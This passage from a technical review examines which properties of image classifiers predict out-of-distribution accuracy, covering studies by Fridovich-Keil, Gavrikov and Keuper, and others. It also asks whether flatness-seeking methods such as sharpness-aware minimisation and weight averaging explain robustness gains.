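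| ObjectNet | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Contrast | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Defocus blur | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

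For non-CLIP models, ID accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet almost perfectly. Amplitude consistent distance is a better predictor on drawings and corrupted images, reaching 0.93 on Gaussian noise, compared with 0.65 for ID accuracy. For CLIP models, ID accuracy predicts well only on ImageNetV2. The high-frequency fraction on phase paths is the best or joint-best predictor on ImageNet-R, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, and the high-frequency fraction on amplitude paths is the best on the three corruptions, with values from 0.90 to 0.95.

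The relationship between the phase fraction and accuracy also changes direction between groups of models. On all eight shifts, a lower fraction goes with higher accuracy among CLIP models, as expected, but with lower accuracy among the others. Pooling all 66 models gives a trend in the same direction as for CLIP, so someone who used it to choose between two standard networks would tend to pick the worse one. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Perhaps a more accurate standard network switches its answer more sharply when the object on a phase path disappears.

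No property explains the other models' accuracy on ImageNet-A well. The highest R-squared is 0.29, partly because the dataset's makers selected photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Gavrikov and Keuper report that the original ResNet-50 scores 0.03% on it. A second ResNet-50 with ordinary training scores 1.85%, although the two differ by less than half a percentage point on ImageNet. The selection also puts a sharp bend in the accuracy trend, which a straight line fits badly even if the property ranks the networks well.

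### Spectral match on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, how well a property predicts accuracy depends on which frequencies a corruption affects. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues identify these frequencies by subtracting each original image from its corrupted copy and computing how much of the difference lies at each frequency. Changes in brightness and contrast are mostly low-frequency, blur and pixelation are in the middle, and random noise is mostly high-frequency. For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set whose images have no matching originals, they instead compare average spectra class by class and find a mostly low-frequency shift.

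The table shows R-squared between ID accuracy and OOD accuracy for each kind of training.

| Test images | Frequency | Ordinary training | AugMix | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Low | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Brightness | Low | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Contrast | Low | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Defocus blur | Middle | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Pixelation | Middle | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
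| Gaussian noise | High | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Impulse noise | High | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

With ordinary training, ID accuracy predicts accuracy well on the low-frequency shifts and poorly on the rest. After training with Gaussian noise, its R-squared on Gaussian noise rises from 0.23 to 0.94. The average slope changes from −1.11 to 0.88, so networks with higher ID accuracy now tend to do better than the others on noisy images, whereas before they tended to do worse. Other properties also become better predictors, with R-squared rising from 0.09 to 0.85 for the within-class pixel score and from 0.23 to 0.70 for amplitude consistent distance.

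Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that these properties predict OOD accuracy better the more closely the spectrum of the training images matches that of the test images. They also find, less surprisingly, that OOD accuracy tends to be higher when the match is closer. Miller and colleagues got a similar effect by giving the noise the same covariance as the images, which changes the shift to suit the training data, whereas training with noise does the reverse.

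The result for Gaussian noise is partly circular, because noisy images are no longer out-of-distribution for a network that trained on them. Impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values, is a fairer test. Training with Gaussian noise raises the R-squared for impulse noise from 0.32 to 0.67 and turns the slope from negative to positive. But Fridovich-Keil and colleagues judge the match by comparing plots of the spectra, without quantifying it, so one cannot calculate how much of the variation it explains. Training with noise also makes ID accuracy a worse predictor on contrast.

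In pruned networks, the direction of the relationship can change even without augmentation. Among initialisation lottery tickets, networks with higher ID accuracy do worse on Gaussian noise, with an R-squared of 0.47. The phase fraction is the best predictor for these tickets, at 0.49, but it also correlates in the unexpected direction. For traditionally pruned networks, no property exceeds 0.24 on Gaussian noise or 0.10 on impulse noise, which is about what chance would produce.

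### Is any property good enough everywhere?

The claim that no single metric rules them all means that no metric is the best predictor on every shift. This standard is hard to meet, since a property can lose first place by a tiny margin. On defocus blur, for example, amplitude consistent distance beats ID accuracy by 0.82 to 0.81 among the non-CLIP models. The July 2022 preprint made a stronger claim, that no known metric was consistently "even a strong explanation" of OOD robustness. The final version, which added four natural shifts of ImageNet, omits those words.

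When all the ImageNet models are pooled, amplitude consistent distance has an R-squared of at least 0.74 on each of the eight shifts. It has the highest R-squared on six of them, and is close behind ID accuracy on ImageNetV2 and the between-class pixel score on ImageNet-A.

This could be an artefact of pooling. CLIP models are more robust than the others, so if they also have a higher consistent distance, the two clusters alone would produce a high R-squared, as the collapsed models did in the census example of Mattioli and colleagues. Pooling explains much of the relationship on ImageNet-A, where R-squared is only 0.15 among the non-CLIP models and the pooled line is steeper than the line within either group. On the other seven shifts, the relationship holds in the same direction within both groups, with R-squared of at least 0.67. On Gaussian noise, pooling lowers R-squared to 0.76, from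 0.82 and 0.93 within the groups.

The CLIP results are weaker evidence than results from 33 independent models would be. The roughly eleven models for each architecture lie on a line in weight space, each mixing the same two endpoints in different proportions. Most properties of the network change smoothly along this line, and any two that rise steadily will have a high R-squared even if they are unrelated. For example, if one quantity equals the mixing proportion and the other equals its square, eleven equally spaced models give an R-squared of 0.93, about as high as the best values in the table. The CLIP pool is therefore closer to three observations than to 33. ID accuracy does badly in this pool probably because it rises towards the fine-tuned end while robustness falls.

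Fridovich-Keil and colleagues fit OOD accuracy rather than effective robustness, so much of a property's predictive power may also come from its correlation with ID accuracy. Their figures still allow a minimum estimate of what a property adds to ID accuracy. For the pooled models on ImageNet-R, ID accuracy explains 40% of the variation in OOD accuracy and amplitude consistent distance explains 81%. A fit on both must explain at least 81%, so the distance adds at least 41 percentage points. For the non-CLIP models, it adds at least 28 points on Gaussian noise but can add almost nothing on ImageNetV2, where ID accuracy already explains almost all the variation.

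This conflicts with the finding by Wenzel and colleagues that accuracy on artificially corrupted images added almost nothing beyond ID accuracy. Their networks all began with ordinary ImageNet pretraining, while this pool includes models trained to resist corruption. Those models have higher OOD accuracy than their ID accuracy predicts, and a test of stability under altered image statistics should detect the difference.

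On CIFAR-10, amplitude consistent distance is a poor predictor for some pools and shifts. Its R-squared falls to 0.04 for traditionally pruned networks on impulse noise. Among initialisation lottery tickets tested on Gaussian noise, networks with a higher distance are less accurate. So the weaker claim, that none of the eight properties is a strong predictor across all pools and shifts, is also correct.

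In the sweep by Jiang and colleagues, the τ of magnitude-aware sharpness, a flatness measure, corresponds to an R-squared of roughly 0.47. Amplitude consistent distance has a higher R-squared in 15 of the 16 ImageNet combinations of shift and group. If flatness reasonably explains ID generalisation, then by the same standard amplitude consistent distance reasonably explains OOD accuracy on ImageNet, apart from ImageNet-A. It fails on pruned CIFAR-10 classifiers, but flatness also does poorly when dropout changes or when the networks are large transformers.

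Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest that CLIP is robust because it is less sensitive to changes in amplitude and phase. The evidence is only correlational, and CLIP's training data remain a rival explanation. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP models on different parts of a dataset and found that the choice of part strongly affected their effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch but hardly affected it on natural photographs. The two explanations are compatible if varied training data make a network less sensitive to amplitude, but no one has shown this. CLIP's advantage is also uneven. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models are more robust than other ImageNet models to six of ten visual factors, including texture and colour, but less robust to unusual poses and partial views.

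### Shape and frequency biases in 48 ResNet-50s

The ImageNet pool mixes architectures, so a property might seem to matter only because it differs between them. Gavrikov and Keuper ruled this out by using 48 networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet without extra data. Fifteen came from adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors, with attacks of increasing strength. Twelve used various forms of augmentation, ten used improved training recipes, and six learned their features by contrastive methods, which compare images without using labels. The remaining five were the original network, three trained on images with artificial textures, and one whose filters stayed random.

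They measured biases, which are preferences for one kind of visual information over another. Researchers had proposed each bias as a reason networks generalise less well than people.

**Shape bias** measures how often people or networks classify an image by its shape rather than its texture when the two conflict, as in a bear covered in clock faces. Answers that match neither are excluded. People score 0.96 on average and the original ResNet-50 scores 0.21, so the network relies mainly on texture.

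**Low- and high-frequency bias** measure how well a network does when only the lowest or highest frequencies of an image remain. Gavrikov and Keuper divide accuracy on the filtered images by accuracy on the unfiltered ones, and average over four filters. The original network keeps 63% of its accuracy with low frequencies and 1% with high ones.

**The critical band** is the range of frequencies in which added noise disrupts recognition. A fitted bell curve gives the band's width, its centre and the network's greatest sensitivity to noise. Subramanian and colleagues introduced the test for networks in 2023 and found that people use a band about one octave wide, while networks use a much wider one.

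The band is hard to measure. The original method counts a frequency as critical if accuracy falls below 50%, but many networks score below 50% even without noise because the test uses grey, low-contrast images. Without a correction, 27 of the 48 networks, including the original network, had an implausible bandwidth of 11,295. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore divide each network's accuracy under noise by its accuracy on noise-free grey images, which gives the original network a bandwidth of 5.67.

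They compared each bias with average accuracy on four kinds of test: ID data (including ImageNetV2), robustness (two sets of corruptions and ImageNet-A), concepts (renditions, sketches and images with artificial textures) and adversarial attacks. Six of the networks illustrate how little shape bias determines these accuracies. The other columns are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-Sketch | Under attack |
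|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer PyTorch recipe | 0.17 | 80.3 | 50.0 | 28.4 | 39.9 |
| Original | 0.21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 24.1 | 18.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8 | 59.5 | 32.6 | 40.4 |
| Adversarial, medium attack | 0.54 | 69.1 | 37.5 | 23.1 | 65.3 |
| Adversarial, strongest attack | 0.72 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 18.6 | 52.6 |
| Artificial textures only | 0.81 | 60.2 | 39.8 | 30.1 | 12.3 |

Combining AugMix with DeepAugment, another augmentation method, gives almost the same shape bias as medium adversarial training, but 22 points more accuracy on ImageNet-C. The two networks with the highest shape bias differ by 12 points on sketches and 40 points under adversarial attack.

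Over all 48 networks, shape bias has a strong negative correlation with ID accuracy. On the other tests, the adversarially trained networks follow a different trend from the rest. As the attacks in training become stronger, shape bias rises steadily from 0.21 to 0.72, while accuracy under attack climbs from 19% to 66% and then falls to 53%. A rank correlation largely fails to capture this relationship because the rising and falling parts cancel. Among the remaining networks, shape bias correlates only with accuracy on concepts, and only moderately.

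Among the adversarially trained networks, the ranking by shape bias almost exactly reverses the ranking by ImageNet accuracy. The obvious common cause is attack strength, which raises shape bias and lowers accuracy. These networks make up nearly a third of the pool and cover a wide range of accuracies, so they can easily dominate a correlation over all 48 networks. Learning rate may similarly have been a common cause behind the correlations between sharpness and performance.

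The other biases are no more consistent:

| Bias | Where it correlates with accuracy | Where it fails or reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency | Adversarial attacks, positively | No meaningful correlation on other tests over all networks; for adversarially trained networks, more bias goes with lower ID accuracy and robustness |
| High-frequency | ID, robustness and concepts, positively | Negative for adversarial attacks; gains level off or reverse beyond a small amount |
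| Critical-band width | Narrower is better for ID and robustness | Wider is better for adversarial attacks; weak for concepts |
| Critical-band centre | None | No correlation even among adversarially trained networks |

High-frequency bias comes closest to a general predictor. This is odd, because people can barely see anything in images that contain only high frequencies, and even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias recognises only about 9% of them. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore doubt that reliance on high frequencies is what makes these networks better. ID accuracy again did well. It did not correlate with performance on adversarial attacks or artificial textures, but its average correlation with the other tests was 0.79.

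They conclude that generalisation is too complex for any one of these biases to explain, even within one architecture, though some may be necessary for it. Results for a smaller set of vision transformers were in line with those for ResNet-50. One limitation of the study is that the adversarially trained networks differ from each other only in the attack, so they are much more alike than the rest. Another is that averaging several datasets into one category can hide a bias that predicts just one of them. Also, one of the concept datasets uses the same artificial textures that three of the networks were trained on, so it is close to ID data for those three.

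### Why a bias can help on one shift and hurt on another

Frequency shortcuts are one explanation for these reversals. A shortcut is a small set of frequencies, usually corresponding to a texture, that is enough for a network to recognise a class. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for such sets in four ImageNet networks. They kept only about 5% of the frequencies in each image, chosen separately for each class, and checked how many images of the class the network still recognised. A ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the full images of window screens, and 94% when only the selected frequencies were left.

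Classes with shortcuts had higher accuracy than other classes on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and corrupted images, all of which largely preserve texture. On sketches the advantage nearly disappeared, and on ImageNet-R the classes with shortcuts did worse. Reliance on texture is therefore associated with better or worse OOD performance depending on whether the shift preserves texture, so a property that measures this reliance cannot have the same relationship with accuracy on every shift.

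However, Wang and colleagues compare classes within a network, not networks with each other. Classes with a distinctive texture may simply be easier to recognise in photographs, whatever the network relies on. The network with the most shortcuts, a compact transformer, also did better on corrupted images (57.7% against 48.9%) than a ResNet-50 with similar ImageNet accuracy, so using shortcuts does not necessarily prevent a network from learning other features. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) also rejects the underlying premise, the usual view that these networks favour texture.

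### Comparing the two studies

The two studies support each other mainly because they differ in design. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues kept the shifts separate but, on ImageNet, mixed architectures and training data. Gavrikov and Keuper held architecture and training data fixed but averaged over shifts. The relationships are unstable in both studies, so neither mixing architectures nor averaging over shifts can fully explain the instability.

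In both studies, the most striking reversals occur between groups of networks trained very differently. The groups are CLIP models and other networks in one study, and adversarially trained networks and other networks in the second. A property that depends on the training method can rank networks well within a group and badly across groups. Similarly, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness on CIFAR-10 tracked ID error within a training recipe but not across recipes. In this respect, the OOD results resemble the ID results more than the usual contrast suggests.

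The two results on frequency need not conflict, because they concern different properties and a network could have one without the other. For CLIP, a larger high-frequency fraction on amplitude paths, which reflects how erratically predictions change as an image changes, went with lower accuracy. For ResNet-50, a high-frequency bias, which reflects how much fine detail the network can use, went with higher accuracy.

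Neither study measured flatness, and neither tested whether its properties predict the part of OOD accuracy that ID accuracy does not. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) controls for ID performance in language models by predicting each OOD score from it and then correlating the residuals. Without this control, two OOD scores might correlate only because both rise as the model improves.

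### New properties in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies mostly test new properties instead of repeating these experiments, and several again find that the best predictor depends on the shift. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and examined the features in the layer before the final classifier. The features of all images in one class form a cloud of points. Among other properties, they measured the cloud's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions of spread that matter for classification, and its utility, which is low when the network has compressed the cloud too much.

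In the test on new classes, the networks kept their features frozen and got a new final layer trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Networks with higher dimension and utility did better, while ID accuracy was a weak and inconsistent predictor. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the classes stay the same, higher dimension and utility no longer went with better performance. ID accuracy was the strongest predictor there, though not a reliable one.

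They also compared older and newer weights for the same ImageNet architectures, where the newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy. The two geometric measures correctly predicted which set would do better on new classes in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while ID accuracy did so in about 37%. The measures were right in 80 of 99 comparisons for the convolutional networks, but in only 12 of 27 for three vision transformers, slightly worse than guessing. Learning new classes is also a different problem from recognising the same classes in changed images, so this result extends the earlier ones more than it tests them.

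The dependence on the pool of models is clearest in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (Bae, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), which correlated statistics of the weight matrices with the drop from ID to OOD accuracy in 116 pretrained models for text, images, audio, proteins and other data. Over all the models, the best single statistic had a rank correlation of only 0.245. Dividing the models into 15 groups by architecture and training method, and choosing a statistic for each group, raised the average strength of the correlation to 0.824. The sign of the correlation differed between groups. A higher average stable rank, which measures how evenly a weight matrix spreads its effect over different directions, went with a larger drop for BERT-type language models but a smaller drop for protein models with a similar architecture.

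The reversal fits the other evidence, but the figure of 0.824 is inflated by choosing the best of several statistics in groups of only 5 to 16 models. The number of parameters alone reaches 0.686, and it equals or beats the chosen statistic in six of the 15 groups. Bae and colleagues also correctly predicted the direction for three new families in advance, but two of those families had only two models each, so a guess would have had an even chance of being right in each. Each group was tested on only one main shift, so it is unclear whether its statistic would work on a second.

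Two other papers argue for a single predictor. *STAMP* (2026) scores how consistently a model responds to inputs with the same meaning, an idea close to consistent distance. It tested 71 models on nine benchmarks of medical and natural images, and one version of the score had a rank correlation of 0.984 with accuracy on ObjectNet across 27 ImageNet models. But ID accuracy already predicts ObjectNet accuracy very well. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found an R-squared of 0.97 among the non-CLIP models, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.98. High correlations on shifts where ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy poorly, such as ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A, would be stronger evidence.

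*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) proposes a score based on circuits, the parts of a network that produce its prediction for a class, and on how much they stay the same across domains. It proves that, under its assumptions, this score ranks models in the same order as their OOD accuracy, defined as expected accuracy over a distribution of domains. Averaging over domains produces a single ranking even if the models' order changes from shift to shift, so the theorem does not contradict the finding that the best predictor on one shift can fail on the next.

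## Training interventions: do flatter models become more robust?

The correlations between flatness and accuracy may reflect a common cause, such as the learning rate. A stronger test is to train networks with a method that favours flat minima and see whether accuracy changes. Two such methods, sharpness-aware minimisation and weight averaging, raise ID accuracy. Weight averaging also raises OOD accuracy by a few points on a standard benchmark, but the evidence suggests that flatness is not the main reason.

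### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) instead lowers the highest loss within a small distance ρ of them:

minimise over w: max L(w + δ), over all δ of length at most ρ

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Finding the true worst point nearby would take too long, so each training step approximates it:

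1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ uphill along that gradient.
3. Compute the gradient again at this higher point.
4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary downhill step using the second gradient.

A step therefore needs two gradient computations instead of one. The two valleys used earlier, a flat one with loss 0.5w² and a sharp one with loss 50(w − 5)², show SAM's effect on a single weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary step from w = 5.1, where the gradient is 10, lands exactly on the sharp minimum at 5. SAM with ρ = 0.1 first moves up to 5.2, where the gradient is 20, so its step ends at 4.9. The next step returns to 5.1, and the weight keeps alternating between these two points. In the flat valley, SAM ends within 0.001 of the minimum.

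Foret and colleagues report that SAM improved results on nearly every ID test. On CIFAR-100, a wide ResNet's error fell from 16.1% to 12.8%. On ImageNet, the benefit to ResNet-50 grew with training time, from 0.4 percentage points after 100 passes through the data to 1.4 points after 400. SAM also made the minima flatter by at least one measure. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

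Some results suggest that SAM does not work exactly as its objective implies. Its approximation leaves out some second-order terms, and in a first experiment, restoring them made the results worse. SAM also worked better when it computed a separate uphill move for each small subset of a batch, although the theorem behind it concerns the loss on the whole training set. Sharpness computed on small subsets also predicted the generalisation gap better, so the theorem may not describe the relevant kind of flatness.

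SAM also improves accuracy when some training labels are wrong. After Foret and colleagues randomly changed 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, ordinary training reached 68.8% accuracy on clean test images and SAM reached 93.4%. This could matter for robustness, because Sanyal and colleagues found that memorising wrong labels can make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises. But Foret and colleagues did not test their networks on shifted data.

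### A strong baseline for OOD accuracy

Much of the evidence on shifted data comes from DomainBed, a benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) released with *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Its datasets include PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome. A network trains on all but one of a dataset's domains, then classifies images from the one left out.

Researchers had proposed many algorithms for domain generalisation but tested them with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. Some papers did not say how they chose settings and may have used the test domain to do so. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight of these algorithms. They gave every method the same architectures and 20 random combinations of settings per test domain, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They concluded that carefully tuned ordinary training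 performed as well as the best algorithms. It also beat the best earlier published results, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on OfficeHome. Part of that advantage came from a larger network, since they used a ResNet-50 and most earlier work on PACS had used a ResNet-18. A gain of one or two points on these datasets therefore means little unless the baseline had the same network and as much tuning.

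### Averaging the weights

Late in training, a network's weights keep moving around a region of low loss. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages copies of the weights saved at intervals, which tends to give a point nearer the centre of the region. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) adapted SWA to shifted data in *SWAD*, which averages the weights from every training step over part of the run. Averaging starts when the loss on held-out images from the training domains stops falling, and ends once that loss has stayed well above its earlier low, by 30% on most datasets.

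On PACS, they measured accuracy both on new images from the training domains and on the domain left out:

| Training method | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.6 | 85.3 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 97.6 | 83.8 |
| SAM | 97.4 | 85.5 |
| SWA | 97.1 | 85.9 |
| SWAD | 97.7 | 87.1 |

All four alternatives improved ID accuracy. SAM's OOD gain was not statistically significant, and CutMix lowered OOD accuracy. SWAD and CutMix have almost the same ID accuracy but differ by 3.3 points OOD, so better ID accuracy cannot explain SWAD's gain. Cha and colleagues attribute it to flatness. They measured how much the loss rises under random changes to the weights, and SWAD had the flattest minimum in every comparison on PACS. They also prove a bound on OOD error, but flatness and the difference between the domains appear in separate terms.

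Across five DomainBed datasets, SWAD's OOD accuracy averaged 66.9%. DomainBed's figure for ordinary training is 63.3%, but Cha and colleagues got 64.2% when they reran it, partly because they trained for three times as long on DomainNet. The fairer estimate of the gain is therefore 2.7 points, not the 3.6 they emphasise. The best of the 14 other methods with results on all five datasets beat the rerun baseline by only 0.3 points. SWAD also raised the accuracy of a network trained on ImageNet from 76.5% to 77.0% on ordinary images and from 36.7% to 38.8% on ImageNet-R.

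Cha and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately on PACS and VLCS. SWA with a constant learning rate had an average OOD accuracy of 81.6%. Averaging the weights after every step raised this to 81.7% alone, choosing the averaging period by the held-out loss raised it to 82.2% alone, and both changes together raised it to 83.0%. Choosing the period this way excludes weights from before the network has learned enough and after it has begun to overfit, which could improve accuracy even if it had no effect on flatness.

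### Similar flatness, different OOD accuracy

Cha and colleagues found that combining SWAD with SAM averaged 65.5%, 1.4 points below SWAD alone. If flatness were the reason for SWAD's success, adding SAM should have improved the result.

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) looked into this conflict in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained networks on three OfficeHome domains (clip art, product images and photographs) and tested them on the fourth, art. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian. SAM's minima were at least as flat as those from a moving average, which averages the weights from the 100th batch to the end of training. This was true on both the training domains and the test domain, but the accuracies differed:

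| Training method | Accuracy on art (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.9 |
| SAM | 63.5 |
| Moving average of one run | 65.0 |
| Average of 20 runs | 67.3 |
| Average of 20 runs, each with SAM | 66.7 |

SAM was 1.5 points less accurate than the moving average despite similar flatness. Combining the two gave flatter minima than either alone, but lower accuracy than the moving average alone. Flatness alone therefore doesn't explain why weight averaging works.

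Flatness may still contribute, because Art is only one of the four OfficeHome domains. Across all four, Cha and colleagues report 67.6% accuracy for their rerun of ordinary training, 69.6% for SAM and 70.6% for SWAD. SAM therefore achieves two-thirds of SWAD's gain on OfficeHome, and it is slightly ahead of SWAD on VLCS. But on the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita, SAM reaches 43.3%, below both ordinary training (47.8%) and SWAD (50.0%). So a method that reliably finds flatter minima can raise or lower OOD accuracy, depending on the dataset.

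### Diversity as a rival explanation

Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging works because it resembles an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. They show that when the networks' weights are close together, averaging the weights gives nearly the same predictions as the ensemble. For squared error, the expected error of an average of M networks is then approximately

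bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance

The bias is the error that remains after averaging over all possible training runs. The variance is how much single runs' predictions scatter around that average, and the covariance is how much different runs deviate in the same direction. Suppose the variance is 1 and M is 20. With a covariance of 0.9, the last two terms add up to about 0.91, so averaging hardly helps, but with a covariance of 0.3 they add up to about 0.34. Averaging therefore helps most when the networks make different mistakes.

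This could explain why the benefit is larger on shifted data. Under assumptions that suit very wide networks, Ramé and colleagues prove that the variance grows as the test images become less like the training images. The training data constrain predictions on such images less, so the runs disagree more. The bias depends on a different kind of shift, a change in the relation between images and labels. If a colour indicates one label in training and the opposite label in testing, every run learns the same wrong rule and averaging cannot correct it. Weight averaging failed on coloured handwritten digits with this kind of reversal.

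To increase diversity, they averaged networks from separate runs that began with the same pretrained weights but used different settings. These averages gradually became more accurate than averages of the same number of snapshots from a single run. Averaging also improved accuracy more when the networks were more diverse, as measured by how often two networks made errors on different images rather than the same ones. Snapshots from a SAM run were less diverse than snapshots from ordinary training, which would explain why SAM and weight averaging combine badly.

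The improvement from true ensembles is even harder to explain by flatness, because an ensemble has no single set of weights whose flatness could produce it. In one set of runs on the five DomainBed datasets, average accuracy was 64.6% for ordinary training, 66.6% for a moving average of the weights and 66.8% for an average of the weights from 20 runs. Averaging the predictions of 20 networks, without averaging any weights, gave 67.1%.

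However, diversity does not fully explain these figures. Averaging across 20 separate runs was only 0.2 points better than averaging within one run, even though separate runs are more diverse. Ramé and colleagues attribute this to a few bad runs on Terra Incognita and DomainNet. Leaving out networks that lowered the held-out accuracy raised the average to 67.0%. Their theory also does not explain why SAM, which does no averaging, improved accuracy on OfficeHome.

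### Better accuracy at sharper minima

SAM may not even need to find flatter minima to improve accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues also included SAM in their comparison of matched ResNet-18s. They report averages over ten pairs of networks:

| Dataset | SAM | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Fisher-Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 72.0 | 58.6 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 79.4 | 66.3 | 0.107 |
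| CIFAR-100 | No | 53.0 | 38.8 | 0.294 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 55.6 | 41.9 | 0.399 |
| TinyImageNet | No | 50.3 | 28.3 | 0.479 |
| TinyImageNet | Yes | 53.7 | 29.0 | 0.427 |

On both CIFAR datasets, SAM improved accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images, but the minima became sharper by the Fisher-Rao norm and two other measures. On TinyImageNet, the minima became flatter, but accuracy on corrupted images hardly changed. The CIFAR gains on corrupted images were close to those on ordinary images, so they provide little evidence of robustness beyond what higher accuracy on ordinary images would bring.

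These results seem to contradict the drop in curvature that Foret and colleagues measured, but the two studies used different networks and measures. SAM protects against a worst-case change to the weights, computed on a small batch, which does not guarantee a low value on every measure of sharpness. Differences in confidence may also affect the Fisher-Rao norm here, as they may in the comparison of networks trained with and without augmentation.

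In a smaller experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues varied sharpness by changing the data. They trained networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. They conclude that sharpness partly reflects how tightly the boundary has to fit between the classes, which varies by task and need not affect accuracy.

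### Flatness combined with invariant features

Flatness might be more useful when combined with information about how domains differ. Cha and colleagues achieved their best average accuracy, 67.3%, by combining SWAD with CORAL, which makes the mean and covariance of a network's features similar across the training domains. CORAL alone reached 64.5%.

Kim, Lim and Song (2022) argue in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* that a network is more likely to use several invariant features if its minimum is flat for every group of training examples, such as ducks on grass or ducks on water. An invariant feature indicates the class in every domain. A network that recognises ducks only by their webbed feet ignores misleading backgrounds, but it fails on a duck whose feet are under water. A robust network should also use the beak and the tail.

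The algorithm first makes SAM's uphill move, using the loss on all the training data and scaling the move to the size of the weights. It then computes each group's loss at that point and gives the groups with the highest losses the most influence on the next step. Ordinary worst-group training uses only the losses at the current weights, so it can converge to a minimum that is sharp for one group.

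Kim and colleagues report better performance than existing methods on several kinds of shift. However, their motivating example assumes the link between flatness and features. They give the network two weights, one for each invariant feature, and treat a feature as well learned if the loss is flat in the direction of its weight. The example shows that the algorithm favours solutions that are flat for all groups, but it cannot show that such solutions use more features in a real network. Unlike ordinary sharpness measures, the algorithm also requires a group label for each training example.

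### Is flatness necessary for generalisation?

In *Flatness Is Necessary, Neural Collapse Is Not* (NeurIPS 2025), Han, Adilova and colleagues added a term to the training loss that discouraged flat minima. They studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training data long before it does well on new data. The added term hindered the network from moving beyond memorisation. They concluded that flatness is necessary for generalisation.

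Opazo (2026) questions that step in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*. The added term uses a quantity that is easier to compute than the intended sharpness measure and never smaller than it:

B = ‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × (1 − Σ pₖ²)

Here W contains the weights of the last layer, h is the list of features entering that layer, and pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. Adding the same number to all the class scores does not change the probabilities, but it can change B. For example, with three classes and a single feature equal to 1, the weights 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10, but the sum of squared weights rises from 5 to 365, so B becomes 73 times as large.

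Opazo made 45 pairs of networks with the same predictions but a hundredfold difference in B. After one training step with the added term, the two networks in every pair made different predictions. Their predictions still matched when he first removed the part of the weights that all classes share. He deliberately made the difference in B extreme. In five normally trained ResNets, B began only 10% to 12% above its corrected value and moved closer to it during training, so this flaw alone may not have distorted the original experiment much.

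Opazo also ran the training experiment. In five CIFAR-10 runs, networks with the added term were on average 10.6 points less accurate on test data than networks without it. They gained 11.9 points after he removed the term, although the optimiser settings changed at the same time. No run both memorised the training data and fell at least ten points behind on the test data. On modular addition, a standard grokking task, none of the runs that eventually generalised did so with the required delay of 3,000 steps, and three had not generalised after 100,000 steps. Opazo concludes that these experiments do not settle whether flatness is necessary.

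The last factor in B is zero when the network is certain of its answer and largest when it considers all classes equally likely. A term that rewards high values of B therefore also rewards uncertain predictions, which could delay generalisation regardless of any effect on flatness. These experiments also measure performance on ID data, and a property could be necessary for good ID performance without making a network robust to a distribution shift.

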